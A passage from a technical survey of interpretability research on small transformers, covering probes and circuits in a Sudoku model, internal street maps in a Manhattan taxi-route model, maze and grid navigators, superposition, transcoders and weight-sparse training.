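The unit probes' success is also weaker evidence of computation than it may seem. A digit is present in row 5 exactly when one of nine tokens has appeared, so its presence can be read linearly from the input, like the occupied squares in Othello. Training determined which linear summaries the model keeps, and these evidently tend to be ones that help rule out placements. The task is harder later in a transcript, because abandoned guesses no longer count. Probes trained at the end of the clues still separated available digits from used ones almost perfectly at later positions, though their cut-offs needed adjusting as the grid filled up.

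Shah and colleagues had found signs of candidates in their model's output. They had the model predict a digit for each empty cell, took as many of its top choices as the cell had candidates, and compared them with the solver's list of candidates. The two overlapped by 93% when 35 cells were filled and by 99% when 75 were. This comparison shows that the output follows the rules, but it doesn't show what the earlier layers contain.

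### Marking a digit as used

To test whether the model uses the unit directions, the researchers subtracted a multiple of the direction for "$d$ is still available in this unit" from the residual stream. This should make the model treat $d$ as already present in the unit and avoid placing it there. The edit worked best in the middle of the network, where it lowered the logit of the original placement by 24.8 on average, from 16.8 to −7.9, and changed the top prediction in 99.7% of cases.

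In 73% of cases, the new top prediction was a legal placement on the original board. In the other 27% it was illegal, which suggests that the edit also disturbed something else. Edits in later layers did this more often, lowering the share of legal predictions to about 60%.

The size of the effect doesn't show which later parts read the edited direction. An edit changes the logit of a token $t$ directly, even if every later head and neuron ignores it. Leaving aside the final rescaling,

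$$\Delta\,\text{logit}_t = -\alpha\, w_t \cdot p$$

The unembedding vectors $w_t$ are organised by unit. The vectors of two tokens that place the same digit in the same row have a cosine of 0.20, rising to about 0.36 if the tokens also share a box, while those of unrelated tokens are nearly orthogonal. A direction for "3 is available in row 5" probably overlaps with the vectors of all nine tokens that place a 3 in row 5. Edits in the last layer tested still lowered the logit by 19.2, whereas edits to the last two layers of Hazineh and colleagues' Othello network had no visible effect.

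The study also lacks a control with random vectors of the same length, such as the one Davis and colleagues used in chess. Rodrigues and Kang ran a related control on the recurrent solver. Their probes predicted with about 88% accuracy whether a cell's digit broke the rule for its row, column or box. Removing the probe directions changed the solutions no more than removing random directions did, so the solver does not especially depend on them. It does depend on the recurrent state as a whole, since replacing one entire state with the state from another puzzle cut the share of correct cells by more than 60 percentage points.

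The comparison is loose because Rodrigues and Kang removed directions, while the edits in the transformer pushed activations along them, and the probes had different targets. The recurrent solver's three directions for broken rules were also nearly identical, with average cosines of 0.92 to 0.97, so its probes may have picked up a general sign that a cell was wrong. The transformer has a distinct direction for each unit. Still, the recurrent solver result shows that a clear probe signal in a Sudoku solver can have little causal importance, so the missing control matters.

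### Heads that rule out digits

Some heads in the transformer's middle layers attend from the end of the clues to clues in one part of the grid, such as a box, a band or a stack. *Learning to Solve Constraint Satisfaction Problems with Recurrent Transformer* (2023) reports similar specialisation in a model with one position per cell. With three or more heads, that model's attention formed clearly separate patterns for rows, columns and boxes, and with fewer heads the patterns merged.

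In the newer model a clue can appear anywhere in the list, so a head has to identify the middle columns from the tokens rather than from fixed positions. Attending to a stack doesn't distinguish its three columns, so that distinction must come from what the head copies. The researchers used direct logit attribution to check what one such head writes. If a digit is present in a column, the head lowers the logits for placing it anywhere in that column and slightly raises them in the other two columns of the stack. If the digit is absent from the column, the head raises its logits there. Heads for rows and boxes follow the same pattern.

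A head that covers a stack has to distinguish 27 facts, one for each of the nine digits in each of three columns. Each head can write to at most 72 of the residual stream's 576 dimensions, which is enough to give these 27 facts independent directions but not enough for all 243 facts. This may be one reason the heads specialise.

To test three of the heads, the researchers replaced each one's output at the end of the clues with its average over 1,280 puzzles. They then looked at illegal placements that repeat a digit in a unit, both in the part of the grid the head covers and in a comparable part that it doesn't. (They count layers and heads from 1, so L4H6 is the sixth head in the fourth layer.)

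| Head | Covers | Change in illegal logits there | Change in the control region |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4H6 | Columns 4 to 6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| L5H8 | Rows 7 to 9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| L6H3 | The central box | +0.94 | −0.11 |

Removing the head makes illegal placements more likely only in the region it covers, so general damage to the model cannot explain the effect. The effects are small compared with the typical logit of 16.8 for a correct placement, so other heads and neurons presumably help enforce the same rules.

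### Neurons that select a cell

The residual stream usually encodes the correct digit for a naked single before it reaches the last MLP. The researchers applied the unembedding matrix to the stream just before that MLP and ranked the nine digits for each such cell. The correct digit ranked first in 98.77% of more than a million cases.

The last MLP then helps determine which cell the model fills next. For every pair of neuron and cell, the researchers compared the neuron's average activation when the cell had exactly one candidate with its highest average for any other number of candidates. Most differences were close to zero, but 91 of the 3,456 neurons had a difference above 3.0. These neurons cover the whole grid, with one neuron each for 71 cells and two each for the other ten.

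The output weights of these neurons raise the logits of all nine placement tokens for their cell by about 3.0, with a variation of only about 0.1 between digits. For tokens of other cells, the average effect is −0.02. The neurons thus promote a cell without favouring any digit. If a neuron adds $b$ to all nine logits, the comparison between two digits $d$ and $e$ in that cell stays the same, while the odds against a token $u$ in another cell change:

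$$\frac{P(d)}{P(e)} = e^{(\ell_d + b) - (\ell_e + b)} = e^{\ell_d - \ell_e}, \qquad \frac{P(d)}{P(u)} = e^{b}\, e^{\ell_d - \ell_u}$$

The correct digit therefore keeps its lead within the cell, and the cell gains on the rest of the grid.

The researchers chose 1,000 states with two naked singles and ablated the neuron or neurons for the cell the model was about to fill. The logit of the correct placement fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the logit for the other naked single rose by 0.66. Because the second logit didn't fall on the same board, it is unlikely that the ablation disrupted the model's ability to recognise naked singles in general.

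The 3.0 that the neurons add is presumably the boost per unit of activation, because the researchers obtained it by projecting the output weights alone. An activation of about 3.8 would then account for the whole effect of 11.4, and the cut-off used to select the neurons suggests that activations of this size are common.

Ablating single pattern neurons had far smaller effects in Othello-GPT. The Sudoku model was trained without dropout, which put less pressure on it to develop backups, and the ablated neurons sit in its last MLP, where no later layer can compensate. Training on the Sudoku transcripts also rewards a sharp decision, since the solving program fills naked singles before it tries anything else, whereas Othello-GPT learned to treat all legal moves alike.

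### One cell from clues to output

In one example puzzle, the cell in row 2, column 6 is the only naked single. Its row contains 1 and 6, its column contains 2, 3, 4 and 5, and its box contains 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, so only 8 can go there.

Heads such as L4H6, which covers columns 4 to 6, attend to the clues in column 6 and lower the logits for 2, 3, 4 and 5 throughout that column. Other heads presumably do the same for the digits in row 2 and in the box. These heads don't lower the logit for 8, and heads that cover units without an 8 raise it, so 8 should have the highest logit for this cell before the last MLP. The cell's neuron then activates because only one candidate remains, and raises the logits of all nine of the cell's tokens. The model gives almost all its probability to placing the 8. Many of the next most likely tokens are other digits in the same cell, as expected if the neuron raises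 the cell's tokens regardless of digit.

The researchers also subtracted the direction for "8 is available in row 2" in this puzzle. The model almost stopped predicting 8, but it shifted the probability to other digits in the same cell rather than to another cell. They suggest that one mechanism selects the cell and another selects the digit, which fits the roles of the neurons and heads.

The result is hard to explain if the neuron takes input from the edited direction and fires only for exactly one candidate. If 8 were already in row 2, the cell would have no candidates left, so the neuron should have switched off and the cell should have lost its boost. Either the neuron also fires when no candidate remains, or it doesn't depend on that direction in the expected way. Recording the neuron's activation during the edit would help determine which explanation is right.

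### Do the probes, heads and neurons connect?

The researchers measured the effects of the heads and neurons mainly through the output logits. They did not compare the heads' output with the unit directions, or the neurons' input weights with any probe direction. The three findings are consistent with one account, but the links between them are partly inferred.

The missing test for the heads is whether the OV circuit turns the clue "4 in row 7, column 6" into the probe direction for "4 is present in column 6". It is doubtful that all the tested heads build the information the probes read, because the unit probes are almost perfect by layer 4 and two of the three ablated heads are in layers 5 and 6. These heads also don't appear to use the probed information as their source. They copy from the clues, while the probes read the vector at the end of the clues, and that vector can influence only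 which positions a head attends to. The MLP neurons at that position and the unembedding are the parts most likely to read the probed information directly.

It is also unclear whether the unit directions represent the board or a partly computed prediction. When a head lowers the logits for placing a 4 anywhere in column 6, it writes a vector that points away from the unembedding rows for those nine placements. A probe trained to detect a 4 in column 6 could succeed by finding that vector. The same ambiguity arose with the Othello-GPT neurons that seemed to write "blank".

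A preliminary observation about backtracking fits the second interpretation. In one puzzle, the model guessed a 5 in row 6, column 7, then abandoned the guess after reaching a contradiction. Just before its next guess, the probe indicated that 5 was no longer available in column 7. That was wrong about the board, because the 5 could still go elsewhere in the column, but it would have helped the model avoid repeating the failed guess. After the next placement, the probe again showed 5 as available. One case is weak evidence, but comparing the unit directions with the unembedding rows could test the idea more generally.

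One would compare each neuron's input weights with the probe directions. A neuron that read all nine digits in its cell's three units equally would have a cosine of up to $1/\sqrt{27} \approx 0.19$ with each of 27 orthogonal directions. That is more than four times the standard deviation expected by chance, so a consistent pattern of such matches would be easy to detect.

But adding up those 27 facts would not reliably identify naked singles. In the example, the three units contain 11 digits but exclude only eight different ones, because 1, 3 and 5 each appear twice. Another cell could have a total of 11 and still have several candidates. Some earlier component must therefore count each excluded digit only once, even if it appears in more than one unit. The neurons may read that component's output instead of the directions found by the unit probes, and comparing weights could show which they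 read.

The researchers acknowledge that they studied only one architecture and one type of puzzle, that their causal evidence for the unit directions comes from a single editing method, and that they did not test models trained on transcripts without backtracking. Their account of the neurons covers naked singles, the most common kind of placement, but not hidden singles or guesses. They also did not analyse the QK circuits, so the study does not explain how a head picks out the clues in its part of the grid. Every query they examined comes from the same marker, so a head might only need a key direction shared by, say, all tokens in columns 4 to 6. Testing the QK matrices on the token embeddings would be a first step, but by layer 4 earlier layers have changed the vectors the heads read.

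## Navigation models whose internal map and behaviour disagree

The Sudoku model completes almost every puzzle, so its behaviour gave the researchers no reason to doubt that it represents the grid. The Manhattan taxi model is harder to interpret because its routes and activations suggest different conclusions. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained the model and concluded from its routes that such models are "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City". In September 2026, Beckmann and colleagues examined the same network's activations and found a nearly complete map.

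### Routes that contradict the street map

The training routes run through a street graph with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 connections. Each sequence consists of an origin, a destination, moves in eight compass directions, such as N or SW, and an end token. Vafa and colleagues trained separate models on shortest paths, on shortest paths under simulated traffic, and on random walks. The random-walk model, which did best, has 1.5 billion parameters in 48 layers and learned from 91 million routes. For new pairs of origin and destination, 99% of the routes it generated were valid. Its top prediction for the next move was legal nearly 100% of the time, and a linear probe on its last layer identified the current intersection with 99% accuracy.

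Next-move accuracy is a weak test, though, because different positions often allow the same next moves. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game like Connect Four with 7 columns and 1,000 rows, in which players may use any column that isn't full. A model that ignores the board and always gives each column a probability of 1/7 makes legal predictions on more than 99% of boards. Two positions may differ only in what they allow many moves later, so a better test compares longer sequences of moves.

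Their compression test compares two routes of equal length that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The researchers sample 30 continuations of one route and check whether the model gives every token in them a probability above 1% after the other route. If any token falls short, the pair fails. The random-walk model passed for only half of the positions tested, although it scored 100% when the researchers compared only single next moves. It scored at least 0.99 out of 1 on a companion test, which checks whether the model distinguishes positions that differ.

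The researchers also drew the map implied by 6,400 of the model's routes. Their program kept the real intersections and added a false street only when it could not otherwise follow a route. The resulting map had streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. To check whether a few random mistakes could produce such a map, they changed the direction of one move in 20% of a set of correct routes, matching the share of the model's routes that were invalid. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one.

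In a final test, the researchers overrode the model's choice 75% of the time with the legal move it ranked lowest, and only 51% of its routes were then valid. The shortest-path model was much more fragile. When the researchers overrode 10% of its moves, 6% of its routes were valid. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* (2024) presented the results as showing that a model can give near-perfect directions without an accurate internal map.

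A transformer can pass these tests. In the comparison described earlier, the Othello network trained on random games scored 0.98 on the compression test, while the one trained on championship games scored 0.00.

### The map in the activations

Beckmann and colleagues derived a direction for each intersection without training a classifier. They averaged the residual stream over many visits to intersection $v$ and subtracted the overall average:

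$$u_v = c_v - \bar{c}$$

For 99.6% of intersections, choosing the closest average $c_v$ at layer 18 correctly identified the current intersection on at least 90% of visits in new rides. The input contains only the origin, the destination and the moves, so the model has to compute the current intersection from how the streets connect.

To test whether the model uses these directions, they chose two intersections, $X$ and $T$, that are each one move from the destination but in different directions. The taxi drives to $X$, and an edit at layer 11 then "teleports" it to $T$:

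$$x' = x - 1.5\,u_X + 1.5\,u_T$$

The edit succeeds if the model's top prediction is the move that leads from $T$ to the destination. The model predicted this move in 93% of 200 test scenes, compared with 8% when the edit used the features of random intersections and 0% without an edit. The researchers had used the same scenes to choose the edit's layer and strength, but the edit also worked in a larger test. For 94% of 4,202 intersections, it succeeded in more than half of all suitable scenes.

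Linear probes decoded the position almost as accurately as the averages did (98.1% against 99.7%), but edits along the probe directions succeeded in at most 59% of scenes. In the shortest-path model, the probe was far better than the averages at decoding (92.3% against 53.9%) but worse at steering (20.5% against 35.5%). Evidently, later layers do not always respond to a direction that separates the intersections well.

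The intersection features also encode legal moves. The researchers applied the final rescaling and the unembedding matrix to the averages at layer 31 and counted every move above 1% probability as legal. This recovered the exact set of legal moves for 99.4% of intersections. The evidence for individual streets is somewhat weaker. When the researchers added an intersection's feature and fed the model a move, the intersection feature that grew most was the correct one for 76.6% of streets. Probes trained to predict where each move would lead were right 89.2% of the time at intersections left out of their training.

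The model chooses among legal moves using what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a plane in the residual stream where the angle encodes the direction of the destination with a median error of 18.1°. When they set the angle by hand, the taxi drove in the chosen direction for 12 moves with the same median error. In the experiment described earlier, removing the plane reduced the share of distant destinations reached from 94% to 23%.

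### Why the model gets lost

The taxi model has 4,516 intersection directions in a stream of 1,600 dimensions, and 90% of their variance lies in just 244 dimensions. The average angle between a direction and its nearest neighbour is 48.1°, so a signal for one intersection is partly a signal for others too. Suppose the stream, after subtracting its average, has strength $a$ along the true direction $u_T$ and a remainder $r$ at right angles to it. The score of a wrong intersection $n$, whose direction has cosine $\rho$ with the true one, is

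$$v \cdot u_n = a\rho + r \cdot u_n$$

It exceeds the true intersection's score of $a$ when

$$r \cdot u_n > a(1-\rho)$$

A weak position signal and a large overlap therefore both make mistakes more likely. In a typical mild slip, the signal $a$ is 360 and the overlap $\rho$ is 0.65, so noise of 126 along the wrong direction is enough to cause a mistake. If the signal were 509, the level the researchers restored weak signals to in their repairs, the noise would have to reach 178. Typical noise in these slips is 56, but there are thousands of wrong directions, and the noise along some of them will occasionally be much larger.

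Most slips do no harm, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions. The model often recovers its true position by using the positions encoded at earlier moves. Illegal moves are most common when the taxi has already made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such states make up 0.1% of states in ordinary rides, but 5.4% in the "stress" rides used to reconstruct the map, where they account for 57.4% of the illegal moves. The stress rides are longer, with a median of 32 moves between origin and destination, compared with 9 in training.

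Beckmann and colleagues sorted the illegal moves by what the position code contained just before them. They then removed the noise while keeping the true signal, and measured how much of the probability on illegal moves disappeared:

| State of the position code | Share of illegal moves | Illegal probability removed |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong intersection with a similar direction is strongest | 25% | 80% |
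| The true intersection is strongest, but others promote illegal moves | 24% | 90% |
| An unrelated intersection is strongest | 29% | 63% |
| The model is also close to giving up the ride | 16% | 74% |

They also calculated the true intersection from the moves and added its vector at layer 11 after every move. The share of stress rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, success with detours from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score from 0.524 to 0.691. The improvement shows that later layers can use a strong position signal, but the model cannot reliably produce one itself.

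The signal weakened in about 87% of cases when a distant destination replaced a nearby one, even though the taxi was at the same intersection. The researchers suspect that this weakening is a learned adjustment but do not know its purpose.

### A poor map or poor use of a good one?

Vafa and colleagues count a model as having recovered the world if the sequences it can generate are exactly the valid ones. The taxi model fails by that standard, whatever its activations contain. A driver who receives an impossible direction isn't helped by the model encoding the street correctly. The disagreement is about whether the failures show that the internal map is wrong.

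The compression test is weak evidence that it is. In all 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, the activations identified the same correct intersection at the end of both routes, including the 94 pairs that failed. When they moved only the destination farther away, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167. The test is also very strict. Thirty continuations of 80 moves give 2,400 opportunities for a disagreement. If each occurs independently with probability $q$, the pair passes with probability

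$$(1-q)^{2400}$$

which is only about one half when $q$ is 0.03%. A score near 0.5 is therefore compatible with almost identical behaviour after the two routes.

The reconstructed map is stronger evidence, because the control with corrupted routes rules out the possibility that the model has an accurate map and only makes isolated random errors. The model could still have an accurate map but lose track of its position on it. In the control, the researchers change one move in a correct route and the remaining moves still follow real streets, so the program can repair the route by adding one false street. A model that has lost its position may continue from an intersection far away, and the program may need to add several false streets to follow it.

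Comparisons between models also suggest that the map and its use can come apart. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained smaller models on the same random walks for six passes through the data instead of one. One of these models had an additional objective: to predict its own final-layer vector after the next move, given its current vector and that move. This favours vectors that contain everything needed to update the position. Beckmann and colleagues compared these models with the three original ones:

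| Training | Intersections decoded at 90% or better | Next intersection decoded | Stress rides without an illegal move | Steps with a wrong position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 23.5% | 71.7% | not measured |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 17.1% | 12.2% | 74.7% | not measured |
| Random walks, large model | 99.6% | 89.2% | 91.5% | 1.52% |
| Random walks, small model | 99.7% | 81.9% | 96.7% | 0.56% |
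| Random walks, small model with extra objective | 99.9% | 94.8% | 97.3% | 0.24% |

The small model trained without the extra objective encodes streets no better than the large one, but it loses its position about a third as often. The small models processed about six times as many tokens in training, so longer training may explain the difference better than size does.

The evidence suggests that the random-walk models have a largely accurate map but use it unreliably. An incoherent map fits the evidence less well. The shortest-path models probably have a poorer map, as Vafa and colleagues concluded, but the 12.7% figure exaggerates how poor it is, because it relies on averages and a trained probe decoded positions in the same model much better.

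### Where the taxi model stores its streets

Nearly all of this evidence concerns activations. Reading out the legal moves uses one weight matrix, the unembedding, but the study does not identify any attention head or neuron that builds or uses the map.

To test localisation at the last move of a ride, the researchers removed position information from all earlier moves and recomputed the keys and values that attention heads use. On rides of 27 to 34 moves, decoding accuracy for the current intersection fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. Keeping the most recent earlier position raised it to 60.0%, and keeping six raised it to 91.7%. Removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. Some heads must therefore carry forward earlier position estimates, but the experiment doesn't show which heads do so or what their OV circuits write.

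It also leaves open how the model updates its position. Rides can last almost 100 moves, but the position is readable by layer 18, so the model has too few layers to update it one move at a time. Othello-GPT cannot replay a game for the same reason. The model must combine several moves at once or work from unfinished estimates, and tracing the attention heads could show which it does.

Weights would also provide a more direct test of the map. Manhattan is the same in every training sequence, so the model has to store the streets in its parameters. For example, a neuron could store the street that leads north from $v$ to $w$ by reading the feature for $v$ together with the move N, and writing the feature for $w$:

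$$w_{\text{in}} \cdot u_v > 0, \qquad w_{\text{in}} \cdot e_{\text{N}} > 0, \qquad w_{\text{out}} \cdot u_w > 0$$

where $e_{\text{N}}$ is the direction for the move. A map assembled from such matches would not depend on any particular ride, so it could reveal whether an illegal move has a false street behind it or only a wrong position. The matches would be hard to interpret, however, because superposition makes a neuron that reads $u_v$ respond to other intersections as well.

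Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *ALPINE*, were able to read a map from the weights of much smaller transformers, trained to find paths in graphs of 100 to 500 nodes. To choose a next node $k$ on the way from node $i$ to target $j$, a model needs to know whether an edge leads from $i$ to $k$ and whether $j$ can be reached from $k$. In their simplified one-layer transformer, each kind of knowledge has its own matrix:

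$$\text{logit}_k = W^M_{i,k} + W^V_{j,k}$$

Training raises the weight $W^V_{j,k}$ only when $k$ appears on a training path to $j$, and lowers it whenever the model assigns probability to $k$ while predicting a path to $j$. The weights should therefore record connections that appeared within a single training path, but not connections that can only be inferred by joining two paths.

The researchers also found this pattern in ordinary one-layer transformers, where the large entries of a matrix calculated from the weights matched the real edges of a 100-node graph. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) also recovered the edges of a 100-node graph from a model's weights. But pairs of nodes connected only by joining paths had almost the same weights as unconnected pairs, and Wang and colleagues' models did much worse on routes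 that required joining paths. These failures come from a gap in the stored map, an explanation that Beckmann and colleagues reject for the random-walk taxi model.

### Maze models and the heads that build their maps

A maze model receives a new map with every prompt, so its weights can contain only a method for building an internal map. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) found the adjacency heads mentioned earlier and used linear probes to reconstruct whole mazes from the vector at a single token. Yet the models' paths often passed through walls. On one type of maze, the best model reached the target 99.2% of the time, but only 84.0% of its paths were valid. The researchers did not ablate the heads, so they could not say how much the paths depended on those heads.

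Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, traced how two later models build the map. The input lists each passage as two cells followed by a semicolon. In the first layer, several heads attend from the semicolon to these cells, so they can collect the passage in one vector. The researchers multiplied the cells' embeddings by the heads' OV matrices and compared the results with passage features that a sparse autoencoder had found in the residual stream. In one model, the two matched closely after the researchers allowed for a general "semicolon" feature. Replacing the heads' outputs with their averages from mazes without a given passage also changed that passage's feature.

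This model solved 96.6% of ordinary mazes but failed on mazes with more passages than it had seen in training, because its learned position vectors did not generalise to longer lists. When the researchers switched on the feature for an additional passage without adding any tokens, the model changed its path accordingly in 35% of cases. So its later layers could sometimes use a map that the model could not build from the input. As with the taxi model, failure on an unusual input is poor evidence about what the rest of the network can do.

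### Better-looking maps with the same mechanism

In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) report a case in which the representation changed but the mechanism apparently did not. They trained 12-layer transformers on 4-by-4 grids whose cells had new names in every sequence. One model learned to continue random walks, which alternate between cell names and direction tokens such as NORTH. Another learned to produce the shortest path between two cells after seeing a walk that visited every cell once. They then fine-tuned a copy of the second model to produce shortest paths after seeing random walks of 10 to 50 steps instead.

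In the random-walk model, a linear probe could read a cell's coordinates by layer 8, with an $R^2$ of 0.93. To test when the model no longer needed the directions, the researchers set the activations at all earlier direction tokens to zero at the input to a chosen layer, then had the model complete a loop of 4 to 12 steps. Accuracy was close to zero when they did this in the early layers and 100% from layer 8 onwards, so by then the necessary information was available elsewhere.

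Two-step loops only require reversing the last move, and the model could solve them without the earlier direction tokens from layer 2. Several heads in layer 1 attend to the cell before the current one, which is where the reversal leads. The researchers also copied the output of layer 1 at a direction token from one prompt into another with a different direction. In 97.4% of trials, the model then predicted the cell in the copied direction. Six of the layer's twelve heads could each produce this effect at least 60% of the time when the others were switched off, so removing any one of them might have had little effect.

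The original shortest-path model solved every problem in its training format but none with walks of other lengths. In plots of its activations, cells on opposite sides of the grid's central axis were almost indistinguishable. After fine-tuning, the plots showed a noisy but recognisable grid through the middle layers, and accuracy on walks of 10 to 50 steps was above 97%. Yet zeroing the direction tokens had the same effect as before fine-tuning. Accuracy recovered only gradually from layer to layer, and the model depended on those tokens in all 12 layers.

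So a clearer map in the activations does not show that the model has begun to navigate by it. The finding is also limited because the plots show only the directions in which the activations vary most, and the researchers did not report coordinate probes for the shortest-path models. Continued dependence on the direction tokens does not prove that a model lacks a map, because earlier layers may have stored parts of the map at those positions, and zeroing the activations would erase those parts too. Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge that they have not identified the mechanism behind the shortest-path models' failures. Comparing what the later heads copy from the direction tokens before and after fine-tuning would help show whether the copied information is single moves or parts of a map.

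## Making weights readable when neurons mix several meanings

Comparing neurons' weights with probe directions works well in Othello-GPT partly because ownership and blankness take up only 124 of the residual stream's 512 dimensions, so their directions hardly need to overlap. A language model has to represent names, grammar, facts and writing styles in a stream that often has only a few thousand dimensions. Like the taxi model with its intersections, language models appear to store more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Superposition works because most features are absent from any given text, but a neuron that reads one feature also picks up a little of others.

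Superposition is a likely reason why many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things and a single feature often involves many neurons. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* summarises an early attempt to fix this with a different activation function. For 35% of the neurons in an ordinary model, people could quickly find a clear hypothesis about what activates them. The new function raised this share to 60%, but it may have made the remaining features even harder to find.

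### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a model stores three features in a two-dimensional stream and spaces their directions evenly:

$$f_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad f_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad f_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

Each pair of feature directions has a cosine of −0.5. Suppose also that probes find these directions, and that a neuron with no bias detects feature 1 using input weights $w = f_1$. The neuron's weights then have a cosine of −0.5 with the probe direction for feature 2, which seems to show that it checks for the absence of feature 2 but comes entirely from the angle between the two features. When feature 2 occurs alone, the neuron's input is −0.5 and its output is zero, the same as when no feature is present. The negative cosine affects the output only when features 1 and 2 occur together, lowering the input from 1 to 0.5.

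The weights can also be ambiguous. The three directions add up to zero, so for any neuron

$$w \cdot f_1 + w \cdot f_2 + w \cdot f_3 = 0$$

and no neuron can read one feature without reading at least one of the others. A neuron with $w = -f_3$ has cosines of 0.5, 0.5 and −1 with the three directions. Its weights fit "feature 1 or feature 2" and "not feature 3" equally well. To choose between these descriptions, a researcher has to know which features occur in practice and what later layers do with the neuron's output.

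Neurons can still be good units for explaining a single behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs after phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars". They kept the neurons with the largest estimated effects and set each of the others to its average value. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved almost all of the model's preference for the right verb. This circuit is as compact as one made of sparse autoencoder features. Earlier studies treated the coordinates of the MLP's output vector as neurons, and circuits of those are about 100 times larger. However, the result covers one grammatical contrast in templated sentences, and the same neurons may do something else in other texts.

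### Replacing an MLP with a transcoder

A transcoder is a sparse substitute for an MLP layer. It receives the same input $x$ and learns to produce nearly the same output, but it has many more features than the stream has dimensions, and only a few of them are active at a time:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{MLP}(x) \approx W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each feature has an encoder vector $f_{\text{enc}}$, which it reads, and a decoder vector $f_{\text{dec}}$, which it writes. These correspond to a neuron's input and output weights, but the features usually have clearer meanings than neurons. Leaving out normalisation, feature $i$ in an early layer directly contributes to the input of feature $j$ in a later layer by

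$$z_i \,(f_{\text{dec}}^{\,i} \cdot f_{\text{enc}}^{\,j})$$

The activation $z_i$ depends on the text, while the dot product depends only on the weights. If the dot product is 0.4 and the earlier feature's activation is 10, the earlier feature adds 4 to the later feature's input. When the connection runs through an attention head, the head's OV matrix transforms the earlier feature's vector before the dot product is taken, and the head's attention pattern scales the result. Researchers chain these contributions into attribution graphs that trace an output, or a probe's score, back to the input.

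These connections describe the transcoder exactly, but they describe the original model only if the model computes its output in the same way. Training rewards a transcoder for matching outputs, whether or not its intermediate steps match the model's. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a toy model with a known mechanism. Features in a cross-layer transcoder write to their own layer and all later ones, so the transcoder can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of single steps that gives the same answer. In a game model, it might connect moves directly to predictions and leave out the board that the model computes in between.

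### Connections in the weights and on real inputs

In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested how much one can learn from the dot products alone. For each transcoder feature, they looked for tokens and earlier features with unusually strong connections to it. They then ran each candidate token through the model on its own and kept only those that activated the feature.

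The two kinds of evidence partly agree about a feature in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B that responds to the word "all". The weights connect it strongly to a feature in layer 18 that responds to the same word. On the prompt "The team completed all", the earlier feature contributed 8.03 to the later one. The embedding of "all" contributed slightly more, 8.91, but its dot product with the later feature did not predict this. The tokens with the largest dot products were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates the feature.

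Checking tokens in isolation can also discard connections that make sense. One feature responds to Python code for drawing plots, and the weights connect it to an earlier feature for "plots" and "plotted". Neither word activates the later feature alone, so the method rejects both, although the connection may well matter inside a program. The method found a confirmed description for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. Most of the other features seem to depend on context. Descriptions based on the texts that activate them most were also poor.

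Interference can explain connections such as the one to "Penh". Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* examines a one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional residual stream. The paper replaces the MLP with a transcoder and multiplies out the connections between all tokens, positions, features and logits, which turns 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million "virtual weights". The largest direct weight from the token "IN" raises the logit for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The model still correctly predicts "E" after the "IN" in ACETYLCHOLINE, because its other parts outweigh this effect.

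The paper then measures how much individual weights change the output and whether they improve the predictions. It finds helpful and harmful weights at every size, so a large dot product is a poor guide to function. There are exceptions, such as a feature for Chinese text whose largest weights do promote Chinese characters. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1 nats. But even after strict filtering, the remaining helpful weights outnumbered the original model's parameters, so they are still far from a short description of the model.

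### Training with few nonzero weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, changed the training instead of analysing an ordinary model afterwards. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to just a few coordinates of the residual stream. Two vectors that share no nonzero coordinate have a dot product of exactly zero, so most accidental matches disappear.

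The researchers devised 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with everything else in the model fixed at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same training loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuit is necessary for the task.

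The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes (neurons and single coordinates) and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. The main components have only 41 connections in total, including the 9 in the circuit, so one could almost trace the mechanism from the weights alone.

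In one model, a second circuit determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that long lists would dilute this signal and cause errors, and the model did fail on them. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

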